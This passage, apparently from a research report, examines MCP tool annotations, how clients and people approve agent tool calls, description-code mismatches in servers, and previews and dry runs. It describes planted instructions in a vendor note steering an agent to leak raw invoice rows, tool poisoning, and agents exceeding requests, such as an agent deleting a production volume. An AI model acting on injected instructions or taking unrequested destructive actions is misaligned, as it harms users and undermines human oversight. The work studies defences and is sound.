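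They also apply to the tool, not to individual calls. Deleting an empty test volume and deleting PocketOS's production volume would carry the same label. The database tool with a free-text `query` field has to be labelled destructive, so even a harmless search gets the warning.

### What use is an untrusted hint?

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". A server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the label would pass every schema check.

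A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes how the maintainers debated whether clients could rely on annotations when they introduced them in 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with annotations it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The maintainers compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients distrust by default, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

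The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that follows them already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, so a label can only make the client less careful. A dishonest server would want this, so the blog post treats a read-only hint from an untrusted server as useless for deciding whether to skip a confirmation.

A client could act on a warning that a tool is destructive even if it doesn't trust the server, because a dishonest server has little to gain from a false warning. This would help only if the client doesn't already ask about unlabelled tools. It would also violate the wording of the rule in the official Python code that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

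The hints make more sense when the client has a reason to trust the server, for instance because the same company runs both. According to the post, most clients treat installing a server as trusting it. The post also reports that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts at the time, so even an accurate label could affect whether a prompt appeared, but the approver would not see it.

The maintainers don't present annotations as a security barrier. They argue that if a proposed label is valuable only when it is true, its author is asking for a contract, which something other than a label has to enforce. They also point out that a tool's risk depends on what other tools the agent has. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe, but if the same agent can also read hostile web pages and send messages to strangers, somebody could trick it into forwarding private mail. People who approve each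 call separately can easily miss such a combination.

Users want different things from annotations, which may explain why the set has stayed so small. The post describes developers of autonomous agents who find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to isolate the agent, and businesses that want many more labels. A group that includes GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft staff is now considering the proposals. One open question in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* is whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would let a server warn about the production volume but not the test one. A draft proposal discussed below, `tools/resolve`, would add checks before a call runs.

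### What servers declare

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how servers fill in their definitions. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 in the official registry, because other studies often use servers already known to work. All were packages from npm, a public code library, that run on the user's own machine. Afsar started each server once, without credentials or repairs, and requested a list of tools from those that responded.

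Only 195 of the 400 servers completed the opening exchange of messages. Of the rest, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available. None of the 2,766 tools on the working servers had a fatal schema error, such as a missing schema or an invalid type, but 58.8% had no annotations.

Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, so no server with both dangerous and harmless tools had annotations on only the dangerous ones. This suggests that annotations depend more on the developer's habits or template than on a judgment about each tool's risk.

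The sampled servers were of a type that made up less than a third of the registry in August 2026, and that share was falling as remote servers multiplied. The absence of schema errors shows only that the definitions were well-formed, since Afsar didn't run tools that change anything to check whether they behaved as defined.

Even on popular servers, many tools lack annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,856 tools from 100 servers that ranked highly on GitHub. Only 325 of the tools, or about 18%, had annotations. Every tool had a description field, but 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security limits or how to prevent misuse.

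In a much larger count, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, asked all 9,234 remote servers in a July snapshot of the registry for their tool lists. They received lists from 4,838 servers, covering 98,291 tools. About three quarters of the tools had at least one annotation, which looks far better than Afsar's result.

Much of the difference comes from one publisher, which ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45% of the tools. It filled in all four annotations on each of its tools.

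| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The last row hardly changes. The 3.1% includes only tools whose developers explicitly declared them destructive. Other tools may also be able to destroy something. By default, the protocol treats a tool with no annotations as possibly destructive, and 26% of the tools had none. Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools also marked read-only, where it has no meaning.

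### What clients do with the hints

Whether a label matters depends on the client. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source programs that can call these tools: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced each program's code to find what happens to an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. An agent from a different vendor repeated this for 20 of the programs and reached the same result every time.

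Of the 41 programs, 32 had no approval step by default. Seven asked before ordinary calls, including Visual Studio Code, which skipped the question for tools marked read-only. One left the decision to a language model, and another, OpenAI's Codex CLI, decided based on the annotations. Except in these last two, marking a tool destructive changed nothing, because the program either asked anyway or never asked.

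The count includes all 16 kits, whose makers mostly expect application developers to add their own approval step. But 16 of the 25 finished applications had no approval step either. Many users are in a worse position than the approver in the earlier examples, who had to work out what an ID referred to, because they don't see the call until it has run.

A server can also ask the user for confirmation itself, by sending a question for the client to display. Yao and colleagues estimate from a sample of 1,000 registry projects that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. One server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the clients in the study don't gate them.

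The researchers found 168 tools that prompt the user by default, but 130 of them can still run without an answer if the client can't display the prompt. They can do so either immediately or after the model sets a flag similar to Railway's `confirm: true`.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing guaranteed that a person would approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%. Each application counts equally, so these figures aren't estimates of how many real calls run without approval.

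If the applications followed the protocol's cautious defaults and asked the user about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But they would also ask about many harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' software flagged as risky but that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

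That burden comes largely from missing labels. A developer who honestly marks a search tool read-only saves the user a prompt, which leaves more attention for the prompts that matter. Labels on harmless tools may therefore be as useful as labels on dangerous ones.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose labels make them look safe. Some of those labels may be correct under the protocol's wording, which contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, but a developer could correctly label an email tool non-destructive under the protocol. An approver worried about a message going to the wrong person could not rely on that label.

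### What the annotations can't express

Trofimov and Novikov also list eight capabilities that a tool would have to offer for a chain of calls to end in a consistent state. The annotations can't fully express any of them. The closest match is `idempotentHint`, which indicates that repeating a call is safe but doesn't supply an idempotency key like VonPay's. Three of the other capabilities would help an approver directly.

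In one example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking succeeds, but together they are €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. A person who approved the two calls separately might have made the same mistake. A price quote, a trial run or a temporary reservation would let the client add up the costs before buying anything.

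A destructive label indicates that a call may destroy something, but not whether anybody can get it back, how long they have or what it would cost. Railway's `volumeDelete` would have warranted `destructiveHint: true` both before and after the company added its 48-hour delay, so the label would not have shown whether the loss was permanent or the customer could reverse it the next morning.

If an agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse that. The salary folder is a similar case. `openWorldHint` can show that outsiders may be involved, but an approver also needs to know who will see the result and whether it can be stopped before they do.

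A developer can add such features to a single tool, perhaps with a `dry_run` field or a sentence in the description. Another server may name the same field `preview`, or make a trial run the default. To offer previews for every tool, a client has to handle each tool's conventions separately.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Even a detailed definition helps only if the code does what the definition describes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, they looked at what it is supposed to do and what else it changes along the way. In simplified notation, a tool is inconsistent if

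**claimed functions ≠ actual functions, or actual side effects ⊄ declared side effects**

where ⊄ means "are not all among". The test for side effects works in one direction only. A description may mention a side effect that never happens, but it may not leave out one that does.

The researchers divide the inconsistencies into seven types. They illustrate most of them with a tool described as "search local files by name".

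| Type | What goes wrong in the example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search too, but the tool searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The description is only "process local files" |
| Undeclared use of resources | The tool first builds an index of the whole disk |
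| Undeclared change | The tool changes who may access the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | The tool sends the search text to an outside server |

To check thousands of tools, they wrote a program that collects the code behind each one, following function calls up to three levels deep. The program then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two questions: whether the tool's description and code agree, and whether they conflict. If the answers contradict each other, the model is given the reasoning behind both and makes a final decision.

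The wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers tested the model on 400 real tools that they had also labelled by hand. When asked only whether description and code agreed, the model found just 47% of the inconsistencies. When asked only about conflicts, it found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false. With both questions and the final decision, it found 97% of the inconsistencies, 4% of its alarms were false, and its overall accuracy was 96.75%.

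The program flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%). Another 2,170 had no description to check, so it flagged 11.2% of the 17,030 tools it could compare. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers.

The true number may be somewhat higher. Half of the 400 hand-labelled tools came from those the program had flagged and half from those it had passed, although it passed far more than it flagged. Among the 200 flagged tools, 8 were false alarms, and among the 200 passed tools, 5 were really inconsistent. Applying these rates to all 17,030 gives

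**1,907 × 0.96 + 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 2,200**

or about 13% of the tools with descriptions. Five misses are a small number to scale up from, so this is only a rough estimate.

The most common problem, found in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was a description that overstated what the tool could do. This usually wastes time, as when an agent picks a tool that can't do the job, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. An agent or person who had read that description could let the call through, expecting another chance to stop the order.

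Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the flagged tools. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was supposed to save generated code to a file, but it also made that file executable. An approver could have carefully read each tool's name, description and arguments without learning of these effects.

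### Error and deceit

Shi, Zhang and colleagues count a mismatch regardless of its cause, because code rarely shows what its author intended. A developer might have switched to an online PDF converter and forgotten to change the word "local" in the tool's description. Someone who wanted copies of other people's documents could publish the same tool with the same description.

Many of the mismatches look like ordinary carelessness. The protocol's Python software can automatically take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its code. Programmers often write these comments for each other and may not realise that a model will rely on them. If there is no comment, the tool is released without a description, which probably explains many of the 2,170 missing descriptions. On servers with several flagged tools, about two thirds of those tools shared their server's most common type of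 mismatch, as one would expect if developers reused a template or repeated a habit.

Comparing a tool's description with its code wouldn't catch an attack called tool poisoning, in which somebody hides instructions to the model inside the description. The description might match the code and still lead the model to do something harmful with another tool.

An approver who clicks "allow" permits the same upload whether the tool's description is wrong by mistake or on purpose, but the remedies differ. A developer who wants accurate descriptions can run a checker before each release and fix any errors it finds. But a dishonest developer can rewrite the code until it passes the checker or, on a remote server, run different code from what they publish. To guard against this, a client needs limits that don't depend on the description, such as blocking a converter's network access.

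The protocol's rule about trusted servers deals mainly with deceit. A company has good reason to believe that its own programmers aren't lying, so the rule lets its client act on their annotations. But they can forget to update an annotation when they change the code. If somebody adds a clean-up step to a tool marked read-only, a client that trusts the company's servers will keep running it without asking anyone.

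## Do people decide better when shown more? An approval experiment from 2026

Resolved names, printed defaults and warning labels add information to the approval prompt, but this helps only if people use it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this by giving 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. People approved fewer harmful requests when the screen showed more information, but even with the best screen they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

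### Four screens for one request

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 people used each screen. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke a limit that the user in the scenario had set.

In one scenario, an agent has to check a company's supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, and the user has told it to send "summary totals only". Instructions that an attacker planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The only problem is the file's contents, which the request doesn't show.

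The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order, including the step where it selected the raw rows.

The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third in a different arrangement. The user's instruction came first. Just above the buttons, the participant saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, with links to the logged steps that supported the statement. The participant still had to work out, without being told, that this broke the user's limit.

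### What people approved

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| User's limits and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

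Each percentage comes from 120 decisions. The workload score is the average of the participants' own ratings of things like mental effort and frustration, and a higher score means more demanding work.

The second screen is the closest to an ordinary tool-call prompt, and people who used it still approved more than 40% of unsafe requests. Careful reading could have helped only partly, because in 80 of the 120 unsafe cases the arguments broke no limit by themselves and the problem lay in an earlier step.

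People refused 68 unsafe requests, more than the arguments alone would seem to allow. Only 40 unsafe requests had arguments that revealed the problem, so at least 28 of those refused had nothing forbidden in their arguments. The same people refused only 12 of 120 legitimate requests, so something about the unsafe ones must have looked odd, perhaps a file name. If an agent made an honest mistake, its request might not contain such a hint.

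The third screen added both the user's limits and the log, so we can't tell from the study which of them helped. That would be useful to know, because the limits might fit on one line while a log can be long. The results from the first two screens are also harder to apply to everyday use, because those screens didn't show the limits, whereas someone approving a request from their own agent usually remembers what they asked for.

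### A difference of ten approvals

The comparison between the last two screens is the most interesting because only the arrangement differs, but it is also the least certain. People approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for the task, the length of the workflow and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Arranging the facts around the consequence might therefore reduce unsafe approvals a lot, have no effect or increase them slightly.

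With 20 people per screen, a few individuals can change the results substantially. Someone who approves everything adds six unsafe approvals, so two such people in the log group would account for most of the difference. The gap of 37 approvals between the first and last screens is much harder to explain this way. The researchers didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't commit to their analysis before collecting the data, and they call the results exploratory.

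The consequence screen did no better than the log when the problem had passed through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. The researchers suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain of steps too much.

The statement in the invoice scenario is also less clear than it looks. The software behind the screen records what the agent reads and writes, and gives each new file the origins of everything that went into it:

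**origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ ...**

Here ∪ means "together with" and ⊇ means "includes at least". This rule keeps the software from losing track of sensitive data, but it treats copying the rows and adding them up the same way, because a harmless file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows. A reviewer has to open the logged steps to see the difference. A statement such as "This file lists 86 individual invoices" (the number is invented) would have been more direct.

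The statements participants saw were correct. In a separate test on 120 requests that broke a limit, the software missed seven and couldn't decide about six. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong statement, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would catch one.

### When unsafe requests are rare

The participants met an unsafe request about every second time, which is far more often than most approvers do. Suppose instead that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. (They probably wouldn't, since people who rarely see a problem tend to stop looking.)

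With the short description, they would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. At the median review times, the work would take a little over nine hours with the consequence screen, compared with four and a half with the short description.

Approvals of legitimate calls fell from 110 to 103 out of 120. Seven extra refusals would be worth accepting to prevent three deletions of a production database, but not to prevent three badly named calendar events. The drop could easily be due to chance, though.

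### Unreadable requests

Most of the violations lay in earlier steps, so the study doesn't measure how much harm opaque identifiers or silent defaults do. No published experiment seems to measure this. One would be fairly simple to run. One group would see `1kQz7VbN0xTfE3mR`, another would see "Salary review, folder with 340 documents", and everything else would stay the same.

The closest studies are about cryptocurrency wallets. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed experienced wallet users six simulated signing requests. One group saw an imitation of an ordinary wallet screen, with raw data or technical fields. The other also saw a plain-language summary, with important fields highlighted and a green, yellow or red risk label.

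| Request | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the explained screen |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Swap tokens between networks | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The two dangerous requests were EIP-712 typed messages, so the first group presumably saw named fields with technical values, like the arguments of a tool call. About a third of that group signed them anyway. The explained screen also made people more willing to sign the two low-risk requests, which is encouraging because an explanation that only frightened people would have lowered the signing rate for every request.

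But the coloured labels may account for much of the effect. Showing people a red label comes close to telling them the answer, which Hossain and colleagues deliberately avoided. Participants also mentioned the labels more often than anything else. The researchers had classed the token swap as medium risk, so it presumably carried a yellow label, and many people refused it. Some complained that they couldn't tell why a request was "medium".

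The numbers should also be read with some caution. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 in each group, but one of their main tests lists 103 participants, and the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51.

A smaller study, *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It split 20 cryptocurrency users into two groups and showed each person five malicious and five harmless transactions. The group that saw only technical data rejected 36% of the malicious transactions. The group that saw explanations written by language models and checked against the transaction records rejected 88%. This group also rejected fewer of the harmless transactions, 8% instead of 12%, although that difference could be due to chance. The explanations both translated the data and pointed out risks, so this study can't separate the two effects either.

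### Approving what nobody asked for

People may approve an action outside the task even when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Every prompt was in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

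The 34 people who had to approve each action separately still allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. This seems to reflect preference more than inattention, since many travellers would be glad to have their flight checked. Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, so we shouldn't expect a clearer prompt to eliminate these approvals. Hossain and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by having the user state the limit.

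### What a high approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93% in its coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that users aren't reading the prompts. If 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, someone who judges every prompt perfectly approves 99.5% of them, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 in 1,000, six times the number of dangerous ones in this example. Some of those refusals are probably for reasons other than danger, such as a command that would work but isn't what the user wanted.

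Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still sees the approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users are willing to say no, but there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a request to run the tests.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt during a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

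The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also explaining why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at risk at the start.

The prompts showed enough for these commands to be recognisable as dangerous, so adding information wouldn't have helped somebody who wasn't looking. Hossain's participants spent a median of 16 seconds on even the shortest prompt, which suggests they were reading. Their results therefore indicate what people can do with better information when they pay attention, and probably overstate how much the same screens would help people who are busy.

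Models can review approval prompts in place of people, but their decisions also depend on what the prompt contains. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of 15 models. Replacing the agent's own description with text generated from the call raised detection of unrequested actions from 30% to 98%. With the generated text, the models also refused 16% of harmless near misses, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

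### Unread and uninformative prompts

The two problems can make each other worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which is easy to read but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This seems plausible, since people have little reason to keep reading text that doesn't help them decide.

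Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review every action closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice and 43% among those who reported none. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless, and the paper notes that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

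People also choose which prompts to read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Because these are self-reports, respondents may be less careful than they say. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests.

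That is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if harmful requests look dangerous. People would probably look twice at `volume_delete`, but probably not at `share_document` with the role "reader" in the middle of a task about sharing a menu.

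## Showing consequences before approval: names, defaults and previews

Before approving a deletion, a person needs to know the resource's name and kind, its environment, how much data it holds, what will happen to its backups, which defaults apply, whom the deletion will affect, and the deadline for undoing it. The server usually has these facts or can look them up quickly, but a typical tool gives the server no way to pass them on before the call runs.

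### A volume deletion, redesigned

Suppose that a hosting company offers agents a tool for deleting volumes. (The company and all the values are invented, but the first version closely follows the third-party Railway tool described above.)

```json
{
  "name": "volume_delete",
  "description": "Delete a volume",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volumeId": { "type": "string", "description": "ID of the volume to delete" }
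    },
    "required": ["volumeId"]
  }
}
```

The company then rewrites the definition:

```json
{
  "name": "volume_delete",
  "description": "Deletes one volume, all its data and all its backups. Support can restore them until undoHours have passed.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volumeId":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^vol_" },
      "environment": { "type": "string", "enum": ["production", "staging", "test"] },
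      "undoHours":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 48, "maximum": 720, "default": 48 }
    },
    "required": ["volumeId", "environment"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The pattern rejects IDs for other kinds of resources. The 48-hour minimum stops an agent from setting the recovery period to zero.

The `environment` field is the most useful addition, even though the server could look up the environment itself, because it makes the agent state which environment it thinks it is changing. The server refuses the call if the agent is wrong, or if the volume also serves an environment that the agent didn't name. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. With this tool, it would have had to write "staging" in the call, and the server would have returned an error before anyone had to review it.

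An agent might respond to the error by trying again with "production". The call is now `{"volumeId": "vol_7c1e90", "environment": "production"}`, and the approver sees this:

```text
Delete the volume "bookings-data" in PRODUCTION?

Holds     Database "bookings", 41 GB, last written to 20 seconds ago
Used by   2 running services, 1,900 requests in the past hour
Backups   14, the newest from 03:00 today. They will be deleted too.
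Undo      Until Thursday 14 May, 10:20 UTC (48 hours, the default).
          After that, nobody can restore the data or the backups.
```

The "Used by" line is the company's best attempt to show who will be affected. The company can count requests, and 1,900 in an hour strongly suggests that somebody still needs the volume. It can't warn that people will be waiting at a car rental desk on Saturday morning, because it doesn't know what its customers do with their databases.

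The tool definition can state some of this in advance. The rest depends on the particular volume.

| Item | What the definition can state | What the server must look up |
|---|---|---|
| Name and kind | It is a volume | It is "bookings-data" and holds a database |
| Environment | The three possible values | This volume serves production |
| Amount of data | Nothing | 41 GB, last written to 20 seconds ago |
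| Backups | The server deletes them with the volume | There are 14, the newest from today |
| Defaults | 48 hours, if the schema is up to date | The value the server will really use |
| Who is affected | Nothing | 2 services, 1,900 requests in an hour |
| Undo | The length of the period | The exact deadline |

The middle column is easy to fill in. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has each tool declare, in a few lines, its effect (none, read, write or destructive), whether repeating a call changes anything further, and a "footprint" pattern, which software can use to work out whether two calls may run together. A sentence about backups is just as easy to add, and it would have been true of every volume at Railway. But the middle column is the same for an empty test volume and a production database, so an approver needs the right-hand column to tell them apart.

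### Getting the lookup to the approver

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol already has a mechanism that could deliver this text. As Model Context Protocol describes it, a server can answer a call with a result of type "input required" instead of carrying it out. For a deletion, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The client sends the call to `volume_delete`.
2. The server looks up the volume, deletes nothing, and returns a question for the user along with a string called `requestState`.
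3. The client shows the question.
4. If the user agrees, the client repeats the call, adding the user's answer and the same string.

The server can use the string, like the token in the two-step APIs described above, to record what it showed the user. The official Python library makes this fairly easy. According to Model Context Protocol's *resolve*, a developer can attach a function that runs before the tool's own code, fills in an argument without relying on the model, and asks the user a question if necessary.

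The drawback is that the user would get two prompts. A client that asks for approval does so before it sends the call, so the first prompt would show only the ID, and the facts would appear in a second prompt after the user clicks "allow". Someone who gets two prompts for every deletion may soon stop reading one of them. It would be better for the client to fetch the facts first and ask once.

### A request about one particular call: tools/resolve

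*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a formal proposal to change the protocol's specification, would add a step before a tool runs. The client would send a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with its annotations adjusted to that call.

The proposal's example is a tool called `manage_files`, which can both read and delete files. Like the database tool above, it has to carry the destructive label, so a cautious client asks for approval even when the agent only wants to read. With the new request, the exchange would look like this, slightly simplified:

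```text
client:  manage_files, arguments { "action": "read" }
server:  manage_files, annotations { "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": false }
```

The client can then let the read through without a prompt. A deletion would still get the destructive label and a question.

The first draft returned only the annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, warned that the protocol could end up requiring several separate checks before a single call, such as one for annotations and another for permissions. He or she asked whether the reply should contain the whole tool definition instead, and SamMorrowDrums adopted the idea. The reply could later include the cost of a call or the permissions it needs. For example, GitHub's server could request access to private repositories only when a call involves one.

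Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal but raised three points. He asked whether the reply should leave out anything that can't change, because if it repeats the tool's schema and the schema differs from the original, the arguments the client has just sent might no longer be valid. He wondered whether support for the request should be a property of each tool instead of the whole server, since few developers would implement it for every tool. He also didn't understand a sentence allowing clients to skip the request where the ordinary annotations are "acceptable". SamMorrowDrums explained that it meant clients that weren't going to ask the user anyway, so the answer would make no difference. The ordinary annotations describe the worst case, so a client that skips the request is no less safe.

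The main benefit would therefore be fewer needless prompts. The request would help little with the volume deletion, because deleting any volume is destructive.

The whole-tool reply could include more than that. Peet noted that the draft doesn't require the other fields to match the original, so a server could presumably write the facts about "bookings-data" into the description. It could also put them in `_meta`, a part of the definition reserved for custom fields. A March post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends `_meta` for experiments but warns that ordinary clients won't read fields they don't support. A company that writes both its client and its server could start using `_meta` for this now.

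The proposal is still a draft. It had no sponsor until early 2026, and according to a later automated message, the sponsor hadn't been active on it for 18 days. In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index did not list it among the accepted or final proposals. To be accepted under the protocol's current rules, the proposal needs a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers.

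### Plans and dry runs that already exist

Cloud administrators have used previews for years. Three well-known ones work quite differently, which is easiest to see from what each shows about deleting a disk.

Terraform is a program that creates and changes cloud resources to match a description in text files. When a user runs `terraform plan`, it reads the files, fetches the current settings of every resource it manages from the cloud provider, and compares the two. It then lists the resources it would create, change, destroy or replace, with totals at the end. Suppose somebody edits one word to move an Amazon disk to another data centre zone. Amazon can't move a disk between zones, so the plan shows that Terraform would destroy the disk and create a new one, a consequence that isn't visible in the edit itself.

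The user can save the plan and later apply exactly that plan. Terraform won't apply it if its own records have changed since it was saved. Those records don't immediately reflect a change that a colleague makes directly on Amazon's website, so this check can miss it.

A plan can also make an important line easy to miss. When Terraform is about to delete an Amazon database, it prints all the database's settings, including `delete_automated_backups`, which is true by default. The approver can learn that the automatic backups will be deleted too only if they notice that line among dozens of others and understand it.

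Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, offers a server-side dry run. The client sends the real request with a flag. The server checks permissions, fills in defaults and applies the administrator's rules as usual, but saves nothing. It then returns the object as it would have stored it. This exposes silent defaults very well, because the server's own code fills them in.

A dry run works less well for consequences that come later. A program in Kubernetes gets its disk through an object called a claim. A dry run of deleting a claim reports only that the server would delete the claim. A separate setting determines what happens to the disk. For disks that Kubernetes creates automatically, the setting is usually to delete them, and other software does so after the server has recorded the claim's deletion. The dry run stops before that point, so it can't show that the data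 will disappear.

**Amazon's DryRun flag**, available on many requests to its EC2 cloud servers, checks only whether the caller has permission. The request returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. The reply doesn't describe the disk or what its deletion would affect. PocketOS's token had permission for everything, so a check like this would have passed, and an agent or a person in a hurry might have taken a successful "dry run" as reassurance.

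| Preview | What happens | What the approver learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Compares the description with existing resources | Which resources will appear, change or go | Effects that Terraform doesn't model |
| Kubernetes dry run | Processes the request but doesn't save it | The object with its defaults filled in | What other software does afterwards |
| Amazon DryRun | Checks permission | Whether the caller may do it | All consequences |

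A client can't treat the three kinds of preview alike just because two of them share a name. If a future protocol lets tools declare that they offer a preview, it should also require them to say which kind.

### Running the command first: the Caper experiment

Running a command where somebody can undo the result is a more direct way to find out what it does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which does this for coding agents' shell commands. Their simplest example is `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a program. What "clean" removes depends on a file in the project, so the approver sees the same text in a project where the command deletes only the build files and in one where it deletes the source code and its history.

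Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, and switches off the network. It runs the command there and records what happens, but holds the output back from the agent. A language model then approves or refuses the command based on the user's request, the conversation, the command itself and a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

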